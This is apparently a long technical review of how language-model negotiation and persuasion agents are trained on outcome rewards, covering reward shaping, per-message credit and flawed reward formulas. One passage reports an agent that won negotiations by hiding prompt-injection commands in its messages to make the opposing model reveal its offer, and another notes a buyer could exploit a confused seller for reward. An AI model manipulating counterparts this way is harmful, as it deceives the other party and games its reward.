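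Adding rewards for progress towards a goal is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that a designer can do this without changing which strategy is best. The designer gives each state of the task a value $\Phi$, called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change in potential at each step. With a discount $\gamma$, the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. These rewards telescope too, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, and turn the original total $G$ into

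$$G' = G + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence the starting state $s_0$, so the last term is the same for every strategy. The term for the final state $s_T$ is harmless only if the agent cannot influence it either. In an endless task this term shrinks to zero, but a conversation ends after a few turns. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

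Liu and colleagues keep the final belief, so a strategy that leaves the persuadee more receptive earns more even if it wins fewer commitments. They acknowledge that this can change which strategy is best. Suppose two strategies both start from a belief of −1, and leave the judge's score aside:

- A direct strategy wins full acceptance 40 per cent of the time and otherwise gets no decision. Its average outcome reward is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the average final belief is 0.2.
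- A gentle strategy wins conditional acceptance 75 per cent of the time and otherwise gets no decision. Its average outcome reward is $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5$, and the average final belief is 0.9.

The direct strategy has the better outcome. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the belief rewards add 0.3 to its total and 0.475 to the gentle strategy's total, which puts the gentle strategy ahead, 0.975 to 0.9. The belief rewards of two strategies can never differ by more than $\lambda$, so a small $\lambda$ changes the order only when the outcomes are close.

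Setting the final belief to zero would restore the guarantee but would also make the belief rewards nearly useless here. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when the only other reward is for reaching a goal, all attempts that miss the goal then have the same total reward. A group of failed conversations would therefore be tied again.

The same is true of individual messages. Apart from the adjustment for the group's average, a message at turn $t$ gets a belief credit of $\lambda(B_T - B_{t-1})/2$, which is proportional to the rise in belief from just before the message to the end of the conversation. With the final belief set to zero, this becomes $-\lambda B_{t-1}/2$, which depends only on what happened before the agent wrote the message, so the credit would be the same whatever the message said.

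PROBE-RPO therefore depends on the same term that breaks the guarantee. In effect, it adds a second outcome reward, for the persuadee's final belief, and adjusts each message's share for how receptive the persuadee already was. This is useful as long as final belief predicts the decision well. It did so for acceptance versus rejection, but not for full versus conditional acceptance.

### A judge that reads the whole conversation

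A judge can also assign credit after the conversation is over. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. The scenarios include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. They have no points or prices to count, so GPT-4o reads the conversation and scores how well the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10.

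GPT-4o then rates how much each of the agent's messages contributed, from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies this rating by the final score. If the agent scored 8, a proposal rated 0.9 earns 7.2 and a greeting rated 0.1 earns 0.8. Yu and colleagues used these rewards to train a smaller reward model, which is given only the conversation up to the message it is scoring. The agent then practises single replies, and this model rewards each one immediately.

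The way credit was divided among messages affected how well agents scored on SOTOPIA's 14 hardest scenarios. A model trained by imitation scored 6.76. Giving every message the full final score lowered this to 5.61, while rating each message separately raised it to 7.21. When the reward also counted how well a message maintained the relationship and sought new information, the score rose to 7.81.

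The judge needed to know how the conversation ended. When GPT-4o rated each message without seeing what came after it, the trained agent scored 6.69, no better than the imitation model. This makes sense because a concession may look weak until the partner offers something better in return. GPT-4o's ratings also agreed fairly well with those of four people who annotated 20 conversations, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.77.

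The main weakness of this evidence is that GPT-4o supplied both the rewards and the scores. Human raters who read the conversations gave the full method 5.89 and the version with goal-based ratings 5.80, a gap of 0.09 compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's scores. Yu and colleagues found that four other language models also favored the full method, so the difference is not peculiar to GPT-4o. But the agent's messages averaged 77 words, up from 37 in the imitation model, and language models may favor longer answers in a way that people don't.

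The human ratings did show some benefit from crediting individual messages. Raters gave the version with goal-based ratings 5.80, compared with 5.41 for an earlier method that trained the agent to imitate its own best conversations. Yu and colleagues did not have people rate the agent trained with full credit for every message, which would have been the most direct comparison.

### Training on one reply at a time

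Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, estimate the value of each message from the results of past conversations, without a judge or any questions to the partner. Their method, IterPO, repeats three steps:

1. The current agent holds a batch of conversations, 400 in their experiments, and a program records the results.
2. A network called a Q-function learns to predict the eventual reward from the conversation so far and the agent's next message.
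3. At points taken from the recorded conversations, the agent writes eight candidate replies. The Q-function scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

To train the Q-function, Jiang and colleagues label each message with the final reward, reduced by 10 per cent for each turn that follows the message. All the messages in a conversation therefore get similar labels, whether they helped or not. But the Q-function learns from many conversations. If questions about the partner's priorities usually come before good deals, the Q-function will predict a higher reward for a reply that asks one.

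The agent needs no partner in the third step, because the Q-function's prediction replaces the rest of the conversation. Ties between replies are rare, since the predictions can take any value. But if all eight replies are equally good, GRPO's scaling can magnify differences that are only prediction errors.

Better single replies add up to better conversations if the Q-function is accurate. Suppose the new agent writes the next message and the old agent finishes the conversation. If the predictions for the new agent's replies are at least as high on average as those for the old agent's, the result will be at least as good on average. The same argument applies to each later message until the conversation ends.

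The guarantee weakens when the Q-function is imperfect. Prediction errors of up to 0.01 allow a loss of up to 0.2, a large part of the rewards in the table below. Predictions are also least reliable for replies that the old agent seldom wrote, which is a good reason to collect new conversations after each round.

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B playing both sides at the start of training. They compared it with an otherwise identical method in which a message is rewarded only if the deal closes immediately after it. In Lewis and colleagues' item-division task, a reward of 1 means an immediate deal worth half the available points, but the other tasks use different scales.

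| Task | Before training | Reward for the closing message only | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price haggling (Craigslist) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Item division (Deal or No Deal) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Campsite supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five terms | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

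Crediting earlier messages made almost no difference in price haggling, where a good closing offer may be most of what the agent needs to learn. It helped more in item division and in the tasks with five issues, where the agent must learn what the partner wants before it can propose a good trade. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the gap in the job-offer task is small enough to be due to chance.

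In one item-division scenario, the agent valued three books and two balls at 2 points each and a hat at nothing, while the partner valued the hat at 6 and each ball at 2. Before training, the two told each other what they wanted but got lost in repeated calculations and never agreed. After four rounds of training, the agent asked about the partner's priorities and immediately proposed to take the books and one ball. The partner accepted, and both scored 8. Across 300 pairs of conversations, each with one from before training and one from after, the share with this kind of trade rose from 72 to 80 per cent. The agent also revealed its own values less often after training.

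Part of the improvement in the table comes from reaching deals faster, because the reward shrinks by 10 per cent with every turn. A 5-point deal now is worth more than a 6-point deal two turns later, which counts as 4.86. But the deals themselves also improved in all six tasks.

These results seem to contradict those of Yu and colleagues, whose agent got worse when every message received the full final score. IterPO labels messages in nearly the same way. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues trained their reward model on conversations between copies of GPT-4o, whereas Jiang and colleagues use the agent's own conversations and collect new ones each round. IterPO's scores also come from the terms of the deal rather than a judge's opinion, so they may be less noisy.

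Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO so that a company could train an agent on logged conversations with its customers, without building a simulated partner. They have so far tested it only on conversations with a language model.

IterPO also cannot learn from failure alone. If the first batch contains almost no deals, the Q-function has almost nothing to predict. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the campsite task with a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, IterPO raised its reward only from 0.02 to 0.06. A simpler method reached 0.23 by reinforcing every message from conversations that ended in a deal and discouraging every message from the others. This method gave the rare deals as much total weight as the many failures, which probably helped more at this stage than assigning credit more finely to individual messages.

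## What does a reward of points or price leave out?

Training on an outcome reward can only teach an agent about things that change the reward. The agent does not learn to refuse a losing deal if it scores the same as no deal, or to avoid angering its partner if doing so doesn't lower the reward. Designers can add a penalty for accepting losing deals, and this appears to work. The partner's feelings are harder to include, because designers cannot tell from the terms of a deal whether the partner would want to deal with the agent again.

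### When a loss scores the same as leaving

In the bargaining game that Bergemann and colleagues define, a buyer with a limit of $b$ who agrees to a price $p$ has the utility

$$U_B = \begin{cases} b - p & \text{if } p \le b \\ 0 & \text{if there is no deal} \\ -\infty & \text{if } p > b \end{cases}$$

and the seller's utility follows the same pattern. Leaving is therefore always better than a deal at a loss. The reward they used for training has no such rule:

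$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so an agent can earn at most 2.5. $R_{\text{parsing}}$ is the share of the agent's messages that contain a readable command, and $R_{\text{execution}}$ is the share of those commands that run. $R_{\text{constraints}}$ checks that the agent does not accept an offer worse than one it has turned down, or propose terms worse than those its partner has turned down. Despite its name, it does not check whether the price is within the agent's limit. $R_{\text{utility}}$ is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal, and 0 if there is no deal or the agent makes a deal at a loss.

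Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 negotiates without any formal mistakes. It receives a reward of 1.5 whether it sells for 25 or walks away.

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate a filtered set of negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. They then trained on the reward with GRPO, in groups of eight conversations, playing buyer or seller at random against a fixed GPT-4.1.

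The evaluation covered 19,200 negotiations and tested each model size untrained, after imitation, and after reward training. Each version played both roles against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training, in 800 scenarios per combination. In half of the scenarios, no price suited both sides. The first two rows below come from scenarios where a good deal was possible, and the last two from scenarios where it was not.

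| Result | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's surplus share (GPT-4.1) | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller's deal rate (GPT-4.1) | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller's losing deals (GPT-4.1) | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller's losing deals (o3-mini) | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation roughly doubled the models' surplus shares, but most of the models closed fewer deals. Reward training then restored the number of deals but reversed the gains in surplus share, leaving most results within two percentage points of where they had started. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller made 1 losing deal in 400 negotiations after imitation and 26 after reward training.

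Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for pushing the agent towards closing deals during training. The agent may gain reward by closing a deal and cannot lose any, while it never gains any by walking away.

This explains the losing deals well, but only partly explains the fall in surplus share. The average utility reward also depends on how many deals the agent closes. After imitation, the 14B seller closed so few deals with GPT-4.1 that it captured at most about 39 per cent of the available surplus, averaged over all negotiations. After reward training it captured about 40 per cent, so its average reward did not fall even though its terms got worse.

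By contrast, reward training made the 8B buyer worse at what $R_{\text{utility}}$ measures. After imitation, it captured about 28 per cent of the surplus on average. After reward training, it would have captured only 20.4 per cent even if it had closed every deal. The consistency checks may have contributed, because an agent that accepts the first offer always passes them, while one that bargains for longer has more chances to fail. One failed check lowers the reward by 0.25, as much as losing a quarter of the surplus would. The cause could also be instability in training, since Bergemann and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot study.

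The 14B seller made losing deals in at most 0.25 per cent of the scenarios without a suitable price, at every stage and against both opponents. A stronger model may stay within its limit even when the reward does not encourage it to, but two models are too few to be sure that size made the difference.

### One bad deal under two rewards

Suppose a buyer with a limit of 50 accepts a price of 60 from a seller whose cost is 60. Bergemann and colleagues' utility term gives the buyer 0, the same as leaving. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on a different formula. With $s$ as the seller's cost, the reward for a deal is

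$$R = \frac{b - p}{|b - s|} = \frac{50 - 60}{|50 - 60|} = -1$$

and the reward for leaving is 0. The absolute value is essential. Without it, the formula would be the ordinary surplus share, and the buyer would earn −10 divided by −10, or 1, the highest possible reward for a deal that loses money.

The penalty lets GRPO distinguish accepting from leaving. Suppose that in a group of eight conversations about these goods, the buyer accepts in four and leaves in four, without formal mistakes. Under Bergemann and colleagues' reward, all eight score 1.5, so the agent learns nothing from the group. If accepting scores −1 and leaving scores 0, the advantages are −1 and 1, and the update makes leaving more likely. A penalty of 0.1 would produce the same advantages in this group because of GRPO's scaling. The formal game's infinite penalty would not work, because the group would have no finite average.

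Liu, Chen and colleagues also limit the reward to between −1 and 1, and their simulated seller cannot sell below its cost. When no price suits both sides, every deal therefore scores −1, however much the buyer loses. If the buyer offers more than its limit, the negotiation ends and the buyer also gets −1. The rate of such offers fell from 10.35 per cent before training to 0.10 per cent after.

This suggests that a small change to the reward can largely fix the problem, although the two studies used different models and opponents. A program could also block any offer or acceptance beyond the agent's limit without any training, because the limit is a known number.

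### Terms that the price does not include

People who haggle over a price often bargain over other things too. In the data of He and colleagues, one seller listed a television at 275 dollars and first offered it at 245, with free delivery if the buyer lived nearby. They settled on 225 with delivery included. The buyer's utility, about 0.2, would have been the same without delivery. Other buyers asked for a couple of films with a DVD player, or offered to let the seller keep a helmet in return for a lower price.

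Bergemann and colleagues' agents can also make side offers. The command for proposing a price includes a field for side offers, and the agents' instructions suggest bonuses and bundles. But utility depends only on the price, so a seller that promises free delivery to get a higher price loses no utility by making the promise. Tabacof and Joglekar's contracts avoid this problem by scoring every term, but the designer must know in advance which terms will matter.

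### The same agent with three different rewards

He et al. trained versions of the same agent on three rewards. The utility reward depended on the agent's own result, the fairness reward rose as the two sides' utilities got closer, and the length reward was the number of messages in the conversation. The table shows how the versions that chose dialogue acts haggled with people. The utility figures are averages over the conversations that ended in a deal.

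| Agent | Deals reached | Agent's utility | Gap between the two sides' utilities | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 84% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Utility reward | 22% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.7 |
| Fairness reward | 68% | −0.28 | 0.56 | 7.1 |
| Length reward | 40% | 0.89 | 1.78 | 11.8 |

The rewards produced distinct habits. The agent trained for utility insisted on its price. The agent trained for fairness aimed for the midpoint between the listing price and the buyer's target. As a seller it could not see that target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price. When the agent trained for length was the buyer, questions made up 42.4 per cent of its messages, compared with 30.2 per cent for other agents. It also put off submitting a formal offer, sometimes even after the two sides had agreed.

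An agent can also prolong a conversation by repeating the same price. In one dialogue, the agent trained for length suggested $36 three times for a fitness tracker listed at $60, apologizing once in between. It then submitted $36 as its formal offer, which the seller rejected.

In conversations with people, none of the three agents beat the imitation model on the measure it was trained to improve. With failed conversations scored as −1, as in training, the agent trained for utility averaged −0.56 and the imitation model −0.11. The agent trained for fairness made less equal deals than the imitation model, and the agent trained for longer conversations had shorter ones. The rewards clearly changed behaviour, but the agents had trained with a partner that gave in too easily.

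However, the comparison on fairness may be too harsh. In He and colleagues' results for price haggling, the fairness gap is always exactly twice the average utility, so it seems to be calculated from averages. An agent that overpaid in half of its deals and underpaid by the same amount in the other half would have a gap of zero, and the imitation model could look fair for that reason.

### Selfish and prosocial contract agents

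Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, varied the reward in a simpler task without language. Two agents decide which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent has a private value for each clause, and its positive values add up to 12 points and its negative values to −12. An offer is a string of six digits, with 1 for each clause to include and 0 for each to leave out. The agents reach a deal when one repeats the offer it has just received, and they have 30 offers to do so.

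Sunder et al. trained selfish and prosocial agents in pairs, with both sides learning, and then had 38 colleagues play three games against each agent. Each side's score is its points divided by the 12 possible. A selfish agent gets its score as its reward if there is a deal, and −0.5 if there isn't. A prosocial agent gets its score only if the deal is Pareto optimal and both sides score above zero, and otherwise gets −0.5.

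| Agent | Partner in training | Deals with people | Agent's score | Person's score | Pareto optimal, with both sides gaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 60.2% |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 59.4% |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 70.9% |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 66.7% |

The agents' own scores hardly varied, but people scored much higher against the prosocial agents and reached more deals with them. The fair reward of Chawla and colleagues produced a similar pattern in conversations, so counting the partner's result may barely lower the agent's own score. But Sunder and colleagues gave people an incentive for each game in which they outscored the agent, so these people had a particular reason to resist selfish agents.

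The prosocial reward also failed in one game between two prosocial agents. The fourth clause was worth −1 to each side, but after going back and forth over other clauses, they agreed to a contract that included it. They scored 10 and 5 points, and would have scored 11 and 6 without it. When a selfish agent played a prosocial one with the same clause values, they left it out.

Prosocial agents were more willing to put bad clauses in their offers, and when both agents did this, neither objected. When agents played the partners they had trained with, 82.3 per cent of games between two prosocial agents ended in a deal that met the prosocial standard, compared with 86.7 per cent when only one was prosocial. Rewarding both agents for a good joint result therefore produced fewer good joint results than rewarding only one, perhaps because a selfish partner objects to bad clauses that two prosocial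 agents would accept.

### What people remember about a negotiation

Even a reward that counts both sides' points ignores how each side feels about the negotiation. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, call these social and emotional results subjective value. They asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in past negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation experts sorted into four groups:

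- feelings about the terms, such as satisfaction with the price
- feelings about oneself, such as competence or loss of face
- feelings about the process, such as whether it was fair
- feelings about the relationship, such as trust in the other side

The study turned these into a 16-question survey, the Subjective Value Inventory. Researchers still use its four groups. For example, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) bases its comparison of AI and human mediators on them.

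To test the questionnaire, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of recycling equipment. Students with more points felt better about the terms, but their points were not significantly related to their feelings about themselves, the process or the relationship. A reward based on those points would therefore have contained almost no information about the last three.

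Near the end of the course, the students rated their earlier negotiating partners as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. Those who had reported higher subjective value gave their partners higher ratings. The points they had scored made no significant difference to the ratings. Students with more points were, if anything, slightly less interested in having the partner as a business contact.

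Feeling good about a negotiation can also be worth money later. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) studied negotiations over two rounds. People with higher subjective value in the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after accounting for their first-round results. They were also more likely to want the same partner again, which their economic results did not predict.

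*Getting off on the right foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) followed people who had negotiated job offers. A year later, those with higher subjective value from the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their job, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on these outcomes.

These findings show that a deal's points are a poor guide to whether the other side will come back. They are associations, so they do not prove that treating a partner better would produce the later benefits. Someone who likes a company, for example, may enjoy both negotiating with it and working there.

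Training usually leaves out the effect on the relationship because each sampled dialogue is a single encounter. The simulated partner has no memory of the last negotiation and does not choose whether to have another. In their survey, Chawla and colleagues point out that most datasets also omit the partner's opinion after the conversation, so an agent that damages relationships can still look successful. Some studies have started to measure more than the outcome. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) added a subjective measure to its price negotiations between language models, because utility does not measure whether a side's demands were met or it would deal with the other side again.

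### The best scorer and the worst impression

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) shows how far the points an agent wins can diverge from the impression it leaves on its partner. The researchers invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, then had the agents play about 120,000 negotiations against one another. After each negotiation, the agents rated their partners using the Subjective Value Inventory. None of the agents was trained on a reward, but the results indicate which strategies a reward of points would favour.

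The agent that won the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other model reveal what it would offer. When the other model then proposed anything less favourable, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. A reward based only on value claimed would have ranked this strategy first, but its partners' ratings put the agent in the bottom 4 per cent of all agents.

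Warm agents, whose instructions stressed friendliness and empathy, got better ratings and reached more deals. They earned fewer points per deal, but in negotiations over several issues they reached enough extra deals to earn more overall. Dominant agents earned more per deal in such negotiations but created less total value for the two sides.

However, an agent can score highly and still leave a good impression. The agent with the best combined results ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its partners' subjective value. Its instructions were to analyse both sides' priorities in detail before negotiating and to keep this analysis hidden. Training only on points could in principle produce a similar strategy, but the reward would not favour it over prompt injection.

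### Adding the partner's view to the reward

Some of these faults come from particular reward formulas rather than from outcome rewards in general. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of losing deals. It is also true of ignoring the partner's points, which a designer can include in the reward whenever a simulation assigns both sides known values. Including them may even improve the partner's feelings indirectly, as it seems to have done with Chawla and colleagues' fair agents.

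A designer could include feelings directly in the reward by having the simulated partner fill in the questionnaire and adding its rating. Some people also negotiated with the agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those from AI agents. That is useful for a rough comparison between agents, but one set of ratings accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the other. An agent trained on AI ratings could learn behaviour that raises those ratings but does not please people.

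Another option is to reward the agent for its total results over a series of negotiations. Suppose a hard bargainer captures 80 per cent of the surplus in each deal, but only 30 per cent of its partners return after each one. It can expect about 1.4 deals with each partner, earning about 1.1 times the surplus of a single deal. A gentler agent that captures 60 per cent and keeps 80 per cent of its partners each time can expect 5 deals, earning 3 times that surplus. Rewarding the whole series would therefore favour the gentler agent, even though the hard bargainer earns more from each deal.

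A reward based on repeated negotiations with the same partner would account for the partner's goodwill without anyone having to measure it. But the simulated partner would have to remember how the agent had treated it and decide, as a person would, whether to return. The reward would also arrive only after several negotiations, so it would be even harder to work out which messages had contributed to it.

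## Have language models learned to negotiate and persuade from final outcomes?

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on outcome rewards and got better results than much larger models without this training. The evidence is strongest for price haggling, where one trained buyer captured nearly twice as large a share of the surplus as GPT-5.4. Whether the buyer learned to persuade is less clear, because opening low and waiting can also bring down a price.

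### A buyer that learned to open low

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to buy products from an untrained copy of itself, using a reward that penalizes deals beyond the buyer's limit. They used 802 products from Amazon listings for training and another 128 for testing. The buyer knows its budget, the seller knows its cost, and each can send at most six messages. Each message contains reasoning that the other side does not see, a short piece of talk, and a formal move such as an offer, a rejection or an acceptance.

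A program intercepts any seller reply that breaks the format or goes below the seller's cost. Otherwise the buyer could earn reward by confusing the seller into selling at a loss. The buyer's reward is its share of the surplus, 0 if the negotiation runs out of turns, or −1 if the buyer breaks the format.

Training took 60 updates of 512 conversations each, and the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

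1. **Low openings (updates 0 to 12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Lower offers led to cheaper deals, so its opening offers fell quickly.
2. **Deadlock (12 to 20).** The openings became so low that many conversations ended without a deal. The reward stopped rising, because the zeros from these failures offset a few very cheap purchases.
3. **Concession (20 to 30).** The buyer opened slightly higher, and the number of deals recovered.
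4. **Renewed pressure (30 to 60).** The openings fell again, but this time the buyer still reached a deal in about 90 per cent of the conversations where one was possible.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) trained a 30B seller to bargain over several products at once and found a similar dip. The share of items sold fell until update 20 and then recovered. The seller's reward rose from −0.329 to 0.407, compared with 0.309 for GPT-5.4.

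The table shows how Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer did on the 128 test products, with four conversations about each.

| Buyer | Reward | Deals reached | Share of surplus per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 reached deals equally often, so nearly all the difference between them was in the price. However, the trained buyer had practised against this same seller in about 31,000 conversations, while GPT-5.4 had not practised at all.

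A fairer test used a seller that neither buyer had trained against. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal 75 per cent of the time and its reward was 0.408. GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached a deal 91 per cent of the time, but its reward was 0.182.

The published figures for this test are not quite consistent. The trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus are both given as 0.408. The share should cover only deals, but the reward should also include the quarter of conversations that ended without a deal, each scored 0, so it should be lower. If Liu and colleagues averaged the reward over deals only, the average over all conversations would be about 0.31. The same correction would lower GPT-5.4's reward to about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still score well above it.

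Liu and colleagues also added a paragraph to the original seller's instructions to make it beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer's reward was 0.695 with the begging seller, 0.499 with the insulting one and 0.117 with the unyielding one, the last about 85 per cent lower than with the original seller. It still did better than GPT-5.4 against all three.

### Words, low offers or patience?

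Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to persuasion and illustrate it with a negotiation over a bottle of cologne. The list price was $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer revealed its $56 budget and paid all of it, which left it with none of the surplus.

The trained buyer opened at 10 and said its budget was tight. The seller replied that it couldn't go below 30. The buyer then offered 25, the seller asked for 35, and the buyer offered 30 as its "best offer". The seller accepted, so the buyer captured 79 per cent of the surplus.

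In this example, the buyer's low opening appears to be the main reason for the low price. The seller named 30 dollars in its first reply, and the buyer eventually paid that. When its cost was the same, the seller had asked for 60 after an opening of 50 and for 30 after an opening of 10. It seems to have based its counteroffer on the buyer's first number, much as people do in studies of anchoring.

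The buyer's words may have helped at the end. The seller noted in its private reasoning that the buyer had capped its offer and that accepting would avoid risking the deal. But it also noted that 30 dollars was well above its cost, and a seller with no other customers gains nothing by refusing such an offer, however the buyer words it.

Patience and better-timed concessions could also explain the fourth phase. A buyer that opens at 10 dollars and then offers 12 will probably not get a deal, but it may get one if it moves to 25 and then 30. Liu and colleagues track the first offer during training, but not the size of later concessions.

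They also cite longer conversations in the fourth phase as a sign that the buyer was talking the seller down. Their own breakdown does not support this well. Where a deal was possible, conversations were longest around the deadlock and then settled at a shorter length, while conversations where no deal was possible stayed long.

The trained buyer reached a deal with the unyielding seller in 40 per cent of conversations, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. This is the best hint that the buyer learned more than to open with a low offer, because a low opening alone should not make a stubborn seller more willing to agree. But the higher rate could be due to persistence, since each further offer gives the seller another chance to accept.

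An ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, could separate these explanations. One test could keep the trained buyer's offers but state each one in a fixed sentence, such as "I offer 25 dollars." If the reward stayed near 0.77, the wording would have contributed little. If it fell to 0.5, the wording would account for about a third of the reward. A second test could fix the opening offer and let the buyer choose everything after it. A third could replace the buyer with a script that opens at a fifth of the budget and raises its offer in equal steps. Liu and colleagues report none of these tests.

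Tabacof and Joglekar say their own study lacks the last two. Reward training in that study also changed how agents opened negotiations. Before training, the 12B seller named contract terms in its first message in 2.4 per cent of conversations, and the 31B seller did so in 26.0 per cent. After training at the higher of two learning rates, these figures rose to 76.6 and 99.7 per cent. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 out of 1 if the buyer had accepted their opening terms unchanged, but they then conceded about 0.13 on average.

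A strong opening cannot fully explain the gains, though, because the seller that improved most, a 4.5B model, named terms in its first message only 20.7 per cent of the time.

### A larger share or a larger total?

The same shift in openings appears in a Microsoft study of an even smaller model. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained Qwen3-4B separately on six tasks, using only an outcome reward. The share of the buyer's openings that were below its target price rose from 3 per cent before training to 78 per cent after. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

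| Task | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item division | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.671 | 0.665 |
| Campsite supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.559 |
| Job offer with five terms | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.590 |
| Price haggling (Craigslist) | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace purchase | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.767 | 0.985 |
| Choosing a meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.573 | 0.702 |
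| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.708 |

A 4B model that matches GPT-5.1 on average is a strong result, but about 84 per cent of the total improvement came from the last three tasks, where the two sides want opposite things and there is little to gain from a trade. The untrained model also had more room to improve on these tasks, since it was already fairly close to GPT-5.5 on the other three. Hua and colleagues had to start the two price tasks with imitation training, so the reward does not explain all of the improvement on them.

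Training on one task helped with others that had a similar structure, but training on a task unlike the rest did not help with any of them. The agents therefore seem to have learned tactics for particular kinds of bargaining more than a general skill.

Tabacof and Joglekar measured whether their sellers created value or took it from the buyer. For the 12B and 31B sellers trained at the lower learning rate, the buyer's loss was about 90 per cent of the seller's gain. At the higher rate, the loss was about half of the gain, and the two sides' combined score rose. Sellers can learn to find better trades from their own score alone, but how much they do depends on the training settings.

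### A seller with three buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a seller a harder task. The seller has one product, three possible buyers and seven messages, and can send no more than three to any one buyer. Each buyer sees only its own conversation. One buyer's budget is 40 to 55 per cent of the list price, another's 65 to 80 and the third's 100 to 115, but the seller does not know which is which. The seller can learn almost nothing about budgets from the opening bids, because a program forces them all to between 25 and 30 per cent of the list price.

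The seller's reward is 0 without a deal and −1 if it breaks the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost. For a deal at price $p$, with cost $c$ and list price $\ell$, the reward is

$$R = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p-c}{\ell-c}\right)$$

All three buyers were copies of the buyer Liu and colleagues had trained in their earlier study, so the seller could not rely on a partner that gave in easily. During training, Qwen3-30B first stopped selling below cost, then closed more deals at poor prices, and finally raised its prices.

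Liu and colleagues tested the seller on 128 unseen products with three buyers like those from training. They changed the market for a second test, giving the seller five buyers and nine messages, letting budgets range from 40 to 115 per cent of the list price, and letting buyers choose their own opening bids. The table shows the share of surplus, calculated with the formula above and averaged over deals.

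| Seller | Reward, three buyers | Deals | Share of surplus | Reward, five buyers | Deals | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.151 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 0.059 | 73.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 0.540 | 70.7% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 0.400 | 95.1% | 42.1% |

With three buyers, the trained seller made 99.5 per cent of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget, compared with 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ask questions in its early messages to find out who could pay most.

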